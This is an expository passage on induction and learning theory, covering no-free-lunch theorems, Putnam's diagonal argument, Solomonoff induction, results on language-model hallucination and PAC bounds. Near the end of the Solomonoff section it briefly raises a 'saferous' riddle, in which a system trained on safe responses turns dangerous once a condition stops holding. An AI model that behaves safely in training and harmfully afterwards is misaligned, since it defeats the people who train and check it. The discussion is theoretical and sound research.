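### No learner succeeds everywhere

The claim that every learner fails in some world is separate and does not depend on weights. Sterkenburg and Grünwald state that for any learner that uses only data, there is a situation in which it does badly and another such learner does well. In the oatmeal example, each rule is wrong every time in one of the eight histories, and a rule with that history built in is right every time.

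Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David prove a well-known version in their textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014). It counts errors on all cases, including those the learner has already seen. Suppose the learner will get m examples and there are at least 2m possible inputs. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Choose 2m of the inputs and make them equally likely to come up.
2. Label each of them by tossing a fair coin. The learner sees at most m of the inputs, so at least half are new to it, and on average it gets half of the new ones wrong. Its expected error is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
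3. This figure is an average over all the ways the coins could have fallen. At least one way of labelling the inputs must give an expected error of 1/4 or more, so fix those labels and forget the coins.
4. Let p be the probability that the learner ends up with an error of at least 1/8. The error can never exceed 1, so 1/4 ≤ p + (1 − p)/8, which gives p ≥ 1/7.

For every learner, there is some fixed target on which, with a probability of at least 1/7, it will be wrong about at least an eighth of the cases. Another learner could still learn that target, since one whose hypothesis class contained only that target would make no errors. The result requires the number of examples to be less than half the number of possible cases, which is easy to meet. A questionnaire with 40 yes-or-no questions has about 1.1 trillion possible sets of answers, and no survey will ever collect half of them.

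The proof doesn't show that anyone is likely to meet such a target, whose labels might follow no law at all. But an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963 shows that any learner a computer can run also fails in some worlds that do follow laws. Given a program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, we can write a second program that runs the first and always outputs the opposite of its prediction. The first program gets every digit of the resulting sequence wrong, even though the sequence follows an exact law and a third program could predict it perfectly.

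Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, collects similar results that don't use weights. He considers infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, and at first counts a learner as successful only if it eventually stops making mistakes. A learner then succeeds on exactly those sequences it would generate by starting from some finite string and repeatedly adding its own next prediction. There are only as many finite strings as whole numbers, but uncountably many infinite sequences, so every learner fails on vastly more sequences than it succeeds on.

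Suppose instead that a learner succeeds if the share of its predictions that are wrong shrinks to zero, even if it never stops making mistakes. It then succeeds on as many sequences as it fails on, but Belot shows that the successes are still rare in another sense, which he explains with a game. Two players build a sequence by taking turns to add as many digits as they like. The first wants the learner to succeed on the finished sequence, and the second wants it to fail. On each turn, the second player can double the length of the sequence, always adding the opposite of what the learner predicts. The learner's share of mistakes then keeps returning to one half or more, so the second player can always win. Belot proves similar results for learners that forecast probabilities, and for programs that only have to predict sequences a program could produce.

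However, some learners in Belot's setting are better than others. He shows how to extend any learner so that it succeeds wherever it did before and also on a further sequence, such as 010101.... The extended learner counts its own mistakes. While the count is even, it follows the original learner, and while the count is odd, it predicts that the digits will alternate. If either method is right from some point on, the extended learner eventually settles on a method that makes no more mistakes. Every learner can be improved in this way, so none is the best.

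### Can experience supply the bias?

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the same counting argument applies when a learner's bias is itself learned from the past. An engineer learns a bias this way by picking a type of network that did well on earlier problems, and evolution may have given people a bias that suited their ancestors.

They suppose that a learner faces N problems in turn, each with its own unknown function from n inputs to k outputs, so there are kⁿ possible functions. After each problem the learner finds out the whole function, which is more than any real learner is told. Predicting the function from the problem's number is then an ordinary learning problem with N inputs and kⁿ possible outputs. After m problems there are k^((N−m)n) ways the rest could go, and each of the kⁿ functions comes next in the same share of them.

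If there are eight kinds of oatmeal and each is either tasty or not, there are 256 possible ways to label them. Suppose a learner has visited a hundred kitchens, and in every one the hot bowls were tasty and the cold ones were not. The next kitchen follows the same pattern in only 1 out of 256 of the ways the remaining kitchens could turn out, the same fraction as for any other labelling.

Evolution can't avoid this either, since the toy population learned only because it started with a bias. Ebtekar and colleagues think real populations also started with one, because molecules form simple machinery more readily than complex machinery. If so, the bias that let evolution learn came from chemistry and existed before selection began.

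The meta-theorem shows that a learner can get a bias from experience only if it already expects new problems to resemble old ones. It doesn't show that experience is worthless, since it counts all continuations equally and is open to the same criticism as the original theorem. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without mathematics, arguing that any procedure for deciding whether a method suits a problem is itself a method whose suitability someone has to decide. The paper grants that reasonable assumptions about the world can make the theorems irrelevant, but holds that this regress remains.

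### Real data have patterns

Engineers have often cited the theorems to argue that every problem needs a learner designed for it. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) infers from the equal averages that "general learning" means nothing until someone specifies a distribution of tasks.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, answer that the theorems should play no part in deciding how to build models, because real data look nothing like the random data on which all learners have equal average performance. They measure this difference with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. Nearly all strings of 0s and 1s have no description much shorter than themselves, and at most about one in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more.

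Goldblum and colleagues trained networks on tables and photographs, then used the networks' predictions to compress the labels. A compressed file has to hold the network, the unpacking code, and the information needed to correct the network's predictions. For most of the datasets, the whole file was much smaller than a plain list of the labels, so the labels were almost certainly not random.

They also prove their own no-free-lunch theorem. If labels are random, a classifier can beat guessing only by storing the answers, so its size limits how well it can do. With 100 million random yes-or-no labels, for example, a classifier that takes a million bits to write down almost certainly can't beat guessing by more than about 0.01 bits per label. If a classifier of that size does much better on a real dataset, the data must contain a pattern.

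To test whether different subjects share patterns, the researchers took tables on topics such as advertising clicks and flight delays and turned each row into a small image, with one pixel for each column. They then trained a network made for photographs on these images. Such networks are designed to detect structure among neighbouring pixels, which these images lacked. The network still classified the rows well, and its bias toward simple functions was enough to explain nearly all of its performance.

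Another experiment combined a small image network, which did better on small datasets, with a large one, which did better on a big dataset, and penalized reliance on the large one. The combination worked well on both kinds of dataset. This is good evidence against the view that each problem needs its own learner. The recent history of machine learning also counts against that view, since a single type of network, the transformer, now handles text, images and tables.

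As an answer to Hume, though, the argument is circular, because it relies on induction to conclude that future data will be compressible from the fact that past data were. The evidence is also selective, because researchers seldom assemble a dataset unless they expect something in it to be predictable. Wolpert had already objected to earlier attempts to refute his theorems by appeal to short programs. These attempts rest on an assumed weighting that favours worlds with short descriptions, and he never disputed that some learners do better under such a weighting.

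### Learners that take a model as input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think machine learning can do without any assumption about the world as a whole. The no-free-lunch theorems apply to learners that turn data directly into predictions, but most standard algorithms also need someone to give them a model. The bakery's program can be seen as an algorithm that takes any set of rules and picks one with the fewest errors on the data, a method called empirical risk minimisation. The baker chose cut-off rules, but the same algorithm would work with any others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think such an algorithm should be judged by how well it uses the model it gets, and that it makes no sense to ask whether it succeeds by itself.

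If the cases are independent draws from one source and the set of rules isn't too large, an algorithm that picks the rule with the fewest errors on the data will provably approach the error of the best rule in the set as data accumulate. An algorithm that picks the rule with the most errors will approach the error of the worst rule instead. Given the six loaves, it would call either all of them mouldy or none of them.

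Wolpert's favourite example involves two scientists with the same list of learning methods. Both use cross-validation, which tests each method on data held back from its training. The first scientist then uses the method that did best, and the second uses the method that did worst. By the no-free-lunch theorem, the second scientist beats the first as often as the first beats the second, if each win is weighted by its size. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the first scientist provably approaches the best method on the list and the second approaches the worst. They can't imagine any condition that would let someone prove an interesting guarantee for the second scientist.

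These results are compatible. In a large domain with random labels, every rule in a small set is wrong about half the time, so the best is hardly better than the worst. The first scientist's guarantee still holds in such a world, but it is useless. Wolpert adds that such guarantees apply to a given world and average over the datasets it might produce, whereas a scientist has one dataset and doesn't know which world produced it. He argues that she can't use the guarantee to draw a conclusion about her own case without some assumption about how probable the different worlds are.

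The guarantee also doesn't help in choosing the model. In the toy example from Ebtekar and colleagues, which uses the numbers 0 to 18, the rule "repeat the input" fits the three cases seen so far (4, 8 and 11). If arithmetic starts again from 0 after 18, this rule is one of 361 of the form ax + b. The rule x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 also fits, and it is one of 361 of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. For an input of 0, the first rule predicts 0 and the second predicts 9.

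Someone made up the second set to fit the data, as most people would say. But if a user had chosen it before seeing any data, the theory's guarantee would have been the same as for the first set. She would need some other reason to think one set more likely to contain a good rule.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this. They say that fully justifying a prediction also requires justifying the model, which rests on earlier inductions. Tracing those inductions back soon leads outside machine learning, to things people believe about bread or oatmeal for other reasons, and then to Hume's original problem. So on their view the theorems don't make his problem any worse. Their account works well for the bakery, where the baker can say why she expects bread to have a cut-off, but less well for large neural networks, where they admit it is hard to tell the method from the model.

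### Wolpert against Schurz

Schurz's meta-induction, which weights methods of prediction by their past success, has a guarantee that holds in every possible world. This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem because the guarantee limits only regret, the amount by which its loss exceeds that of the best method it combines. Consider 1,000 rounds in which each outcome is 0 or 1, and a weighted-average forecaster that combines the methods "always 0" and "always 1". Its regret is at most √(500 × ln 2), or about 19 units. If all sequences are equally probable, each method loses 500 units on average, and so does the forecaster, which therefore does no better than guessing, as the theorem requires. The better method in each sequence loses about 487 units on average, so the forecaster's average regret is about 13, which is within the limit.

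In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, Wolpert (2023) describes Schurz's result as a free lunch that comes from correlations between the errors of different learners. The theorem about equal averages doesn't cover these correlations. In a run of 1,000 zeros, for example, the forecaster loses about 10 units and "always 1" loses 1,000. No sequence produces a similar gap in the other direction, because the forecaster's loss can never exceed that of "always 1" by more than about 19 units. Their averages are equal only because the forecaster does slightly worse in a great many other sequences.

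Wolpert also accuses Schurz of favouring a particular set of weights, Laplace's, under which every *proportion* of 1s is equally probable, instead of every sequence. He says that thousands of experiments in statistical physics contradict this choice. A box of 100 gas molecules illustrates his point. If every arrangement of molecules between the two halves of the box is equally probable, there is almost no chance of finding 90 or more of them on the left. If every proportion is equally probable, the chance is 11/101, or about 11 per cent, which is far higher than in real gases.

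Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies that he doesn't favour this and that meta-induction isn't tied to any set of weights. He is right about his guarantee, which limits regret in each sequence separately and so doesn't depend on probabilities. Weights matter only for estimating how large the forecaster's losses are likely to be, and the gas experiments can't settle that for other subjects unless we generalize inductively from gases.

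## Could a universal learner escape this limit?

Schurz's guarantee holds in every possible world, but it compares the learner only with the methods in its pool. In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed a pool containing every prediction method that a computer can run. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, quotes a textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi that says the idea "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution" to the problem of induction. No computer can run a learner with this pool, although such a learner might seem to need no further assumption about the world because it can settle on any computable pattern.

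### Mixing every program

Solomonoff induction treats the data as a sequence of 0s and 1s and predicts one digit at a time. Computers store text, pictures and measurements in this form, so the restriction excludes little. The learner averages the programs' forecasts as a weighted-average forecaster does, but instead of equal weights, it starts by giving each program a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program gets about a millionth. After each digit, the learner updates by Bayes' rule, multiplying each program's weight by the probability the program gave to that digit, then rescaling the weights to add up to 1.

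A program's starting weight is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. If no program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1.

Suppose the data so far are ten 0s. One program, "print 0 forever", takes 10 bits, and another, "print ten 0s, then 1s forever", takes 20. Both have predicted every digit correctly, so updating leaves the first with 1,024 times the weight of the second. If these were the only two programs, the learner would give another 0 a probability of 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9 per cent.

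### A bound that holds for every sequence

With starting weights like these, logarithmic scoring limits the learner's regret against any program in the pool, and the proof is short. A predictor that gave probability p to the digit that came loses log₂(1/p) bits, which is 1 bit if p was one half and 10 bits if p was 1/1,024. Adding losses corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so a predictor's total loss on a sequence x is log₂(1/ν(x)), where ν(x) is the probability it gave to the whole of x. The mixture gives x the probability

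ξ(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + w₃ν₃(x) + …,

where the w's are the starting weights. No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them, and ξ(x) ≥ wᵢνᵢ(x) for every program i. Taking logarithms gives

L(ξ, x) − L(νᵢ, x) ≤ log₂(1/wᵢ),

where L is total loss. Since wᵢ is 2^(−ℓ), the mixture's regret against any program is at most the program's length in bits. This is true of every sequence, whatever produced it and however long it is.

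For example, if a 1,000-bit program predicts a sequence perfectly, the mixture loses at most 1,000 bits over the whole sequence. It loses at least 1 bit each time it gives the actual digit a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most 1,000 times, even in a sequence of a billion digits.

Solomonoff also proved a convergence theorem, published in 1978, for data that involve chance. It assumes that the source is computable, meaning that some program can calculate the true probability of each next digit from the digits before it. With probability 1, the mixture's forecasts then approach the true probabilities. On average, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of the true source by at most the source's length ℓ. By Pinsker's inequality, a forecast that differs from the true probability by d adds at least 2d²/ln 2 bits to the loss on average. The squared errors therefore add up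 to at most about 0.35ℓ on average. If the source is 1,000 bits long, the forecasts will be off by more than ten percentage points at most about 35,000 times on average, however long the sequence.

These guarantees are strong, but they would not have saved Russell's chicken. If 1 stands for a morning with food and 0 for one without, a hundred 1s followed by 0s is a computable sequence, so the theorem covers it. But if the program for that sequence is 10 bits longer than "print 1 forever", a chicken choosing between the two programs would be about 99.9 per cent sure of food on the 101st morning. When no food came, it would lose about 10 bits, which is within the bound.

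Nobody knows whether the world's sequences all have computable sources, and Sterkenburg thinks the claim is hard to evaluate. The statistician Mark Schervish joked that, as far as he knew, nature was not subject to the same limits on computation as statisticians. But because statisticians are subject to them, the bound can also be read with no assumption about the source, only the assumption that any rival method is a program. The mixture then does nearly as well on every sequence as any method that anyone could use. Sterkenburg compares this with Reichenbach's wager. The mixture also improves on the straight rule, which failed on the sequence of one white ball, two black, four white and so on. A short program predicts that sequence, so the mixture learns it.

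### The sequence that defeats a predictor

Putnam's argument that every program fails on some lawful sequence appeared a year before Solomonoff's paper, and it shows that no program could do all this. His target was Carnap, whose inductive logic he took to be a search for a universal formal method. The argument also covers predictors that forecast probabilities. Take any predictor that a computer can run, and write down a sequence as follows:

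1. Run the predictor on the digits written so far to get its probability that the next digit is 1.
2. If that probability is below one half, write 1. Otherwise write 0.
3. Go back to step 1.

Laplace's rule of succession is a simple example. Before any data, it gives 1 a probability of 1/2, so the first digit is 0. After one 0, it gives 1 a probability of 1/3, so the second digit is 1. After one of each, it gives 1 a probability of 1/2 again, so the third digit is 0. The sequence continues 010101… forever. The pattern is easy to spot, but Laplace's rule never gives the actual next digit a probability above 1/2.

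The same thing happens to every computable predictor, though the sequence is usually more complicated. The three steps are a program, so the sequence is computable. The predictor gives every digit a probability of at most one half, so it loses at least a million bits on the first million digits. A rival that carries out the three steps gives every digit a probability of one and loses nothing. The original predictor's regret therefore grows without limit, and it never learns the sequence.

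Adding that rival to the predictor's pool would let it learn the old sequence, but the repaired predictor is also a program, so the same three steps produce a new sequence that defeats it. Ebtekar and colleagues note that systematically adding such rivals makes the computation much longer and still leaves the predictor open to the same attack. They also note that the rival takes about as long to run as the predictor. Anyone with a copy of a predictor and enough computing power to run it can therefore generate a sequence that defeats it.

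A predictor that learns every computable sequence therefore can't be computable. Solomonoff's mixture learns them all, so no program can calculate it. The obstacle is that many programs run forever without making a forecast, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can identify them.

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin found a partial solution to this problem around 1970. He let the pool include programs that stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next digits may add up to less than 1. One can then approximate the mixture's probability for any string of digits by running all the programs side by side and adding to the total whenever one prints the string. The estimate never falls and approaches the right value.

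A forecast, however, is the ratio of two such estimates, so it can rise or fall. Suppose the estimate for "the data so far, then a 1" is 0.02 and the estimate for "the data so far" is 0.04, which makes the forecast 50 per cent. If the second estimate rises to 0.08, the forecast falls to 25 per cent. If the first then rises to 0.06, the forecast rises to 75 per cent. The forecast eventually settles, but nobody watching can tell when it has.

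Anyone who wants to use the forecast has to stop computing it at some point. As Sterkenburg argues, if a program decides when to stop, the procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument shows that it isn't universal. If no program could make that decision, nobody can carry out the procedure. Sterkenburg prefers to say that there is no universal method, where others might say that Levin's construction comes as close as possible to one. His description seems more accurate, because no real predictor can learn all computable patterns, and that ability was the reason for wanting a universal method.

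### Which programming language?

Even if someone could run the mixture, its weights would depend on the lengths of programs, which depend on the programming language. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, compares a program that prints 0s forever with one that prints ten 0s and then 1s. The first is shorter in an ordinary language such as Python, but one can design what Neth calls a "gruesome" language, whose basic instructions make the second shorter. A learner that weighted programs by their length in that language could predict a 1 after ten 0s. This is a version of Goodman's riddle, because Solomonoff's theory defines simplicity exactly once someone has chosen a language, but gives no reason to choose the language in which green is simpler than grue.

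Defenders reply that the choice of language makes only a limited difference. A program written in one language will run in another if an interpreter is placed before it. If the interpreter takes 500 bits, changing languages lengthens the shortest program for any task, and raises the bound on regret, by at most 500 bits. That hardly matters over a sequence of a billion digits, but it can matter a great deal to someone who has seen only ten emeralds, because 500 bits is enough to multiply a program's relative weight by 2^500. Sterkenburg points out that for any given sequence, there are two languages whose priors disagree about its probability by an arbitrarily large factor.

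The defenders' other reply is that the differences disappear in the long run. Anything that has positive probability under one language's prior also has positive probability under another's. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 implies that two learners with such priors who see the same data will come to agree, with probability 1 according to their own priors. Probability 1 still allows exceptions, and on some sequences two of these learners never agree. But this is true of Bayesian convergence in general, and Neth is willing to accept it.

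### A dilemma about approximations

Neth's own objection is that this reply conflicts with defenders' usual answer to the problem of computability. They say that nobody can calculate the mixture but people can approximate it, for instance by searching for short programs only up to a time limit. Solomonoff called the ideal "a kind of 'gold standard'" for real systems. But any usable approximation is a computable predictor, so there is a computable sequence that it never learns, and its prior gives that infinite sequence a probability of zero. Another approximation will often give zero probability to a different sequence, and the theorem about eventual agreement then no longer applies.

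Two learners can see the same data, update correctly, and still disagree completely. Suppose Ann thinks every digit comes from the toss of a fair coin. Bob gives this idea a probability of one half, and gives the other half to "0s forever". After ten 0s, Bob is 99.95 per cent sure that the next digit will be 0, while Ann still says 50 per cent, as she will even after a million 0s. All 0s is the sequence that Putnam's recipe produces for Ann. Bob becomes almost certain that the 0s will continue forever, which Ann thinks has no chance of happening. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved in 2018 that if one learner gives some probability to an event that another rules out, the first must also give some probability to the two of them ending up in complete disagreement.

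The choice of language is guaranteed to stop mattering eventually only for the ideal mixture, which nobody can run. With approximations, this is not guaranteed. One could accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences, and they would then agree in the long run. But this means assuming in advance that certain computable patterns won't occur, and Solomonoff's theory was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

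Neth considers the reply that an agent might hold the ideal prior and use approximations only to work out what it believes. He doubts that a physical agent can hold a prior that it could never calculate or act on. This seems right, though it depends on what it takes for an agent to have a prior, which he leaves open. His argument shows only that approximations are not guaranteed to agree, so two particular ones still may. It also doesn't count against Bayesians who always thought of priors as personal.

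Sterkenburg goes further and questions whether "approximate the ideal" is useful advice. For any computable method of prediction, however bad, someone can design a language and a time limit under which it counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's mixture. The advice therefore doesn't help an engineer decide which method to build. If she asks for a more natural language, she is asking for an inductive bias that suits her problem, which she would need even without Solomonoff's theory.

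He also denies that the theory justifies Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple hypotheses. The proof of the bound on regret relies on every program having some weight, and it would hold with any other positive weights. One can even construct all of Levin's universal priors from a starting point that doesn't favor short programs. So the guarantee doesn't depend on the preference for short programs, which affects only which patterns the learner picks up sooner.

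On this view, Mingard and colleagues' finding that small networks favour functions with short descriptions is interesting but has little to do with universal induction, because they measured description length with a particular compression algorithm. Sterkenburg thinks the useful question is which data that preference suits.

### Simplicity relative to what the learner already has

In September 2026 Ebtekar and colleagues offered a different answer to the question of language. They agree that "simple" can mean almost anything until someone specifies a language, and propose to replace it with *accessible*. Information is accessible to a learner if a short string is enough to point to it. To give someone the text of *Hamlet*, one could send the whole play, a compressed file, or a short command that downloads it. If the recipient already knows where to find the play, the words "Text of *Hamlet*"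 are enough. Ebtekar and colleagues call everything a learner already has its *information vantage point*.

Formally, let q stand for all this information, such as a snapshot of a computer's disks and of the internet. Let M^q(x) be the probability that a program written by tossing coins, with access to q, prints something that begins with x. This is Solomonoff's mixture again, except that programs can now look things up. Now take a rival predictor with code p. The information that p contains about the data x, beyond what is in q, is

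I(p : x) = log₂( M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x) ),

where M^(p,q) is the mixture with access to both p and q. This is the number of bits the universal learner would save on x if someone showed it the rival's code. Their regret theorem is

L(M^q, x) − L(p, x) ≤ I(p : x) + c,

where c depends only on the basic computer that runs the programs. In words, a rival can beat the universal learner only by as much as its code already contained information about the data that the learner lacked.

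If the learner were given p, it could run p and do at least as well as the rival, up to a constant. Up to that constant, the rival's lead is therefore at most what the learner would gain from having p, which is I(p : x) by definition.

This limit is often much tighter than the length of the rival's code. Suppose the code includes a million random digits that have nothing to do with the data. The older bound allows the rival a lead of more than a million bits, and the new one allows it almost none. A rival with next year's sports results stored in its code can predict them far better than the learner can, but nobody today knows how to write that code.

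Ebtekar and colleagues prove that this last point holds generally. If a procedure r bits long writes the rival's code, perhaps with the help of random numbers, the code will on average contain at most about r bits of new information about the data. The chance that it contains 20 bits more than that is about one in a million, the same as the chance of guessing 20 coin tosses. An engineer can put whatever she knows into her program, but she can't make up further knowledge about data nobody has seen. Applying this result to the engineer requires assuming that her thinking is computable.

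If the chicken had no information about other birds, no method it could have found would reliably have done much better on the 101st morning. The farmer could predict the outcome because he had information the chicken lacked. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest using the ideal learner to judge which real errors are similarly hard to avoid. For example, some image classifiers tell water birds from land birds by whether there is water in the background. If the ideal learner would avoid this mistake given the same photographs, a better algorithm might too. Otherwise, the classifier needs more data or a different assumption. Nobody can run the ideal learner, so for now researchers can only reason about which case applies.

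They present their theorem as the only known answer to their own meta-theorem that experience can't supply a learner's first bias. Their answer, like Schurz's, is that the learner is optimal, though it may not be reliable. They say they can't be sure the universal learner will predict well, only that no realistic alternative will do much better. Schurz's forecaster has the further advantage that people can build it.

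The new proposal doesn't entirely remove the dependence on language. The constant c still depends on the basic computer, which Ebtekar and colleagues say people can choose so as to keep such constants small. More importantly, a learner whose stored programs were all written in terms of grue and bleen would find "all emeralds are grue" more accessible than "all emeralds are green". It would predict blue emeralds in 2051, and by the theorem it would still be optimal given those programs. Ebtekar and colleagues can accept this, since they claim no link between accessibility and truth. They also describe a version of the riddle for AI safety, in which "saferous" responses are safe as long as some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. If the condition held throughout training, a system trained on safe responses has equally been trained on saferous ones. They leave this problem to future work.

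The theorem also applies only to logarithmic loss, under which an uncertain learner can give each outcome a probability of one half and lose only one bit. If the learner must answer 0 or 1, Putnam's construction gives a sequence on which it is wrong every time. Its regret against the better of "always 0" and "always 1" then grows without limit, although both methods contain almost no information. Ebtekar and colleagues answer that computing this sequence requires computing the mixture, which no program can do, so the sequence is unlikely to occur in nature. They suspect that a suitable bound exists, but nobody has proved one. The missing proof matters for agents, which often have to choose one action and can't hedge.

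It is also unclear how a learner with limited time compares with one with unlimited time. Ebtekar and colleagues cite work that trains networks to imitate Solomonoff induction on the output of random programs. They observe that this training can't by itself explain why such networks do well on new inputs, because by the no-free-lunch theorem a network could fit all of its training examples and behave in any way elsewhere.

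### Must language models make things up?

People say a language model hallucinates when it produces plausible but false statements. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use a version of Putnam's argument to prove that no training procedure can rule this out. They imagine a world in which every question has exactly one correct answer, given by a function f. A model is any program that always produces an answer, and it goes through stages as it trains on more pairs of questions and correct answers. They count the model as hallucinating if, at every stage, it gets at least one question wrong.

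One can construct a world that defeats a given model by listing all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, then choosing the correct answers in that order. The correct answer to s₀ can be anything other than the untrained model's answer. The correct answer to s₁ must differ from the model's outputs at stages 0 and 1, and each later answer must differ from the outputs at every stage up to that number. This is not circular, because at each stage the model has trained only on earlier questions. The model at stage 3 then gets s₃ and every later question wrong. However long it trains, it will be wrong on infinitely many questions. The function f that gives the correct answers is still computable, because constructing it only requires running the model.

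The proof doesn't depend on the model's architecture, size or the wording of its prompts. Xu and colleagues conclude that a model can't remove all its own errors by checking its work, and that real models will always hallucinate if people use them to solve every kind of problem. They allow two exceptions. A model that never answers makes no errors, but the argument applies to any answer it gives to a question outside its training data. The theorem also doesn't cover models that get information about f from other sources, such as a database or a calculator.

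The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion about real models doesn't follow from it. The theorem shows that for every model there is some set of truths it would fail to learn, but not that the truths people ask about form such a set. The proof constructs its set only to contradict the model. Since f is computable, another program would answer every question in that world correctly.

Xu and colleagues make a more practical argument from running time. Listing every string of 30 letters from a two-letter alphabet requires writing out more than a billion strings, and the number doubles with each extra letter. A model whose computing time grows much more slowly than that must fail once the strings are long enough. But this only shows that some tasks are too long for a model to finish. It doesn't explain why a model would invent a court case or a date of birth.

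Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, strengthen the theorem by proving that there is a single set of truths on which every computable model errs infinitely often. Those truths can't be computable, since a program that computed them would be a model that made no errors. They also prove that the probability of a hallucination can still be made arbitrarily close to zero, given a suitable training algorithm, enough training data of good enough quality, and some prior knowledge of how long the questions tend to be. They assume nothing about grammar, meaning or the nature of the truth.

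The two results are compatible because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability. Suppose people ask the first question on a list half the time, the second a quarter of the time, the third an eighth, and so on. A model that answers only the first 20 questions correctly is wrong about infinitely many others, but it gives a wrong answer only about once in a million times. Suzuki and colleagues point out that communications engineers have long accepted errors of this kind. They say that if a model hallucinates often enough to be a nuisance, the cause must be its data or its algorithm, not the limit proved by the diagonal argument.

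Suzuki and colleagues seem right about that, but "enough data" can mean an impossible amount. According to a theorem in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook, if nothing is assumed about the truth, a learner that has seen fewer than half of the possible cases does badly on some targets. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 letters. If all of them were equally likely as questions, a learner would need about 10²⁸ examples before the theorem stopped applying. Real models manage with far fewer because real questions and answers have patterns, and the models' inductive biases happen to suit those patterns. Any guarantee that relied on this would need an assumption about the world that Suzuki and colleagues deliberately avoid.

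Their result also covers only questions that come from the same source as the training data. A small average probability of error on those questions does not guarantee a small one if users start asking about new subjects, or if someone with a copy of the model searches for questions it gets wrong.

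## What do the guarantees of learning theory promise, and what do they assume?

Suzuki and colleagues' result about hallucinations is one of many guarantees in learning theory. Under these guarantees, a learner will have low error on new cases if it has seen enough examples, its hypothesis class contains a good enough rule, and the new cases come from the same source as the examples. The learner can count its examples, but the other two conditions depend on facts about the world.

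### Probably approximately correct

The simplest of these guarantees covers a learner with a finite hypothesis class H, one member of which is exactly right. The learner sees m examples, each an independent draw from one source, and picks any rule in H that fits them all. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, that rule will be wrong about at most a share ε of new cases from the same source, provided that

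m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

The number of examples must be at least the natural logarithm of the number of rules in the class plus the natural logarithm of 1/δ, all divided by ε. Here ε is the error the user will tolerate, and δ is the risk she accepts that a misleading sample will produce a rule with a larger error. Theorists call a rule that meets these terms "probably approximately correct".

Suppose the class contains all 2^20 rules, about a million, that fit in 20 bits. The natural logarithm of that number is 13.86. If the user accepts an error of 5 per cent and a 5 per cent risk, ln(1/δ) is 3.00. Then (13.86 + 3.00)/0.05 is about 337.2, so 338 examples are enough to choose among the million rules.

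The proof defines a bad rule as one that is wrong about more than 5 per cent of cases. The learner can pick a bad rule only if that rule fits all 338 examples. The chance that a given bad rule does so is at most 0.95^338, which is less than e^(−16.9), or about 1 in 22 million. There are at most about a million bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is below 5 per cent.

Each extra bit doubles the number of rules but adds only about 14 examples. But if a learner considers every way of labelling the possible sets of answers to the questionnaire's 40 yes-or-no questions, the formula requires nearly 14 times as many examples as there are sets of answers. The guarantee is therefore useful only to a learner that has excluded most patterns beforehand, which is why Sterkenburg and Grünwald, in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, call this kind of justification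 relative to a model.

If no rule in the class is exactly right, the guarantee is weaker. When m is at least 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε², a learner that picks the rule with the fewest errors on its sample will probably have an error rate within ε of that of the best rule in the class, but the best rule may itself be poor. With the same numbers as before, this guarantee needs 14,042 examples instead of 338.

For infinite classes, theorists replace the number of rules with the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. The bakery's cut-off rules have a VC dimension of 1. They can label any single loaf good or mouldy, but no cut-off labels a younger loaf mouldy and an older one good.

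### Narrow classes and limited data

When no rule in the class is perfect, a learner's error has two parts. The approximation error is the error of the best rule in the class, and more data do not reduce it. The estimation error is the extra error from picking a worse rule than the best one because the data were limited.

Suppose half of the bakery's loaves are brown and go mouldy on day 4, half are white and go mouldy on day 6, and their ages are spread evenly from 1 to 10 days. A rule that uses only age must misjudge half of the loaves aged 4 or 5, so the best cut-off has an error of 10 per cent. If the program has seen too few loaves and puts the cut-off at day 7, it also misjudges every six-day-old loaf, and its error is 20 per cent. More loaves would remove half of that error, but to remove the rest, the baker has to allow rules that also use the type of flour.

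For forecasts of a quantity, statisticians often divide the error differently. Imagine many copies of a learner, each trained on its own sample from the same source, all forecasting the same new case. Their average squared error is

bias² + variance + noise.

The bias is the gap between the copies' average forecast and the true average outcome. The variance measures how widely their forecasts scatter around their own average, and the noise measures how widely the outcomes scatter around theirs. The learner who could reach only the top layer of the urn had a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16/n. (Bias in this sense is a number. An inductive bias is a preference among patterns, and it produces the numerical kind when it doesn't suit the problem.)

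A learner that fits straight lines to a curve shows how the bias persists. Let the truth be y = x² with no noise, and let x be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The learner picks the line with the smallest average squared error on its sample. As data accumulate, its line approaches the best one, x − 1/6. That line is too low at both ends and too high in the middle, where it gives 1/3 at x = 1/2 although the truth is 1/4. Its mean squared error is

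∫(x² − x + 1/6)² dx = 1/180, with the integral running from 0 to 1.

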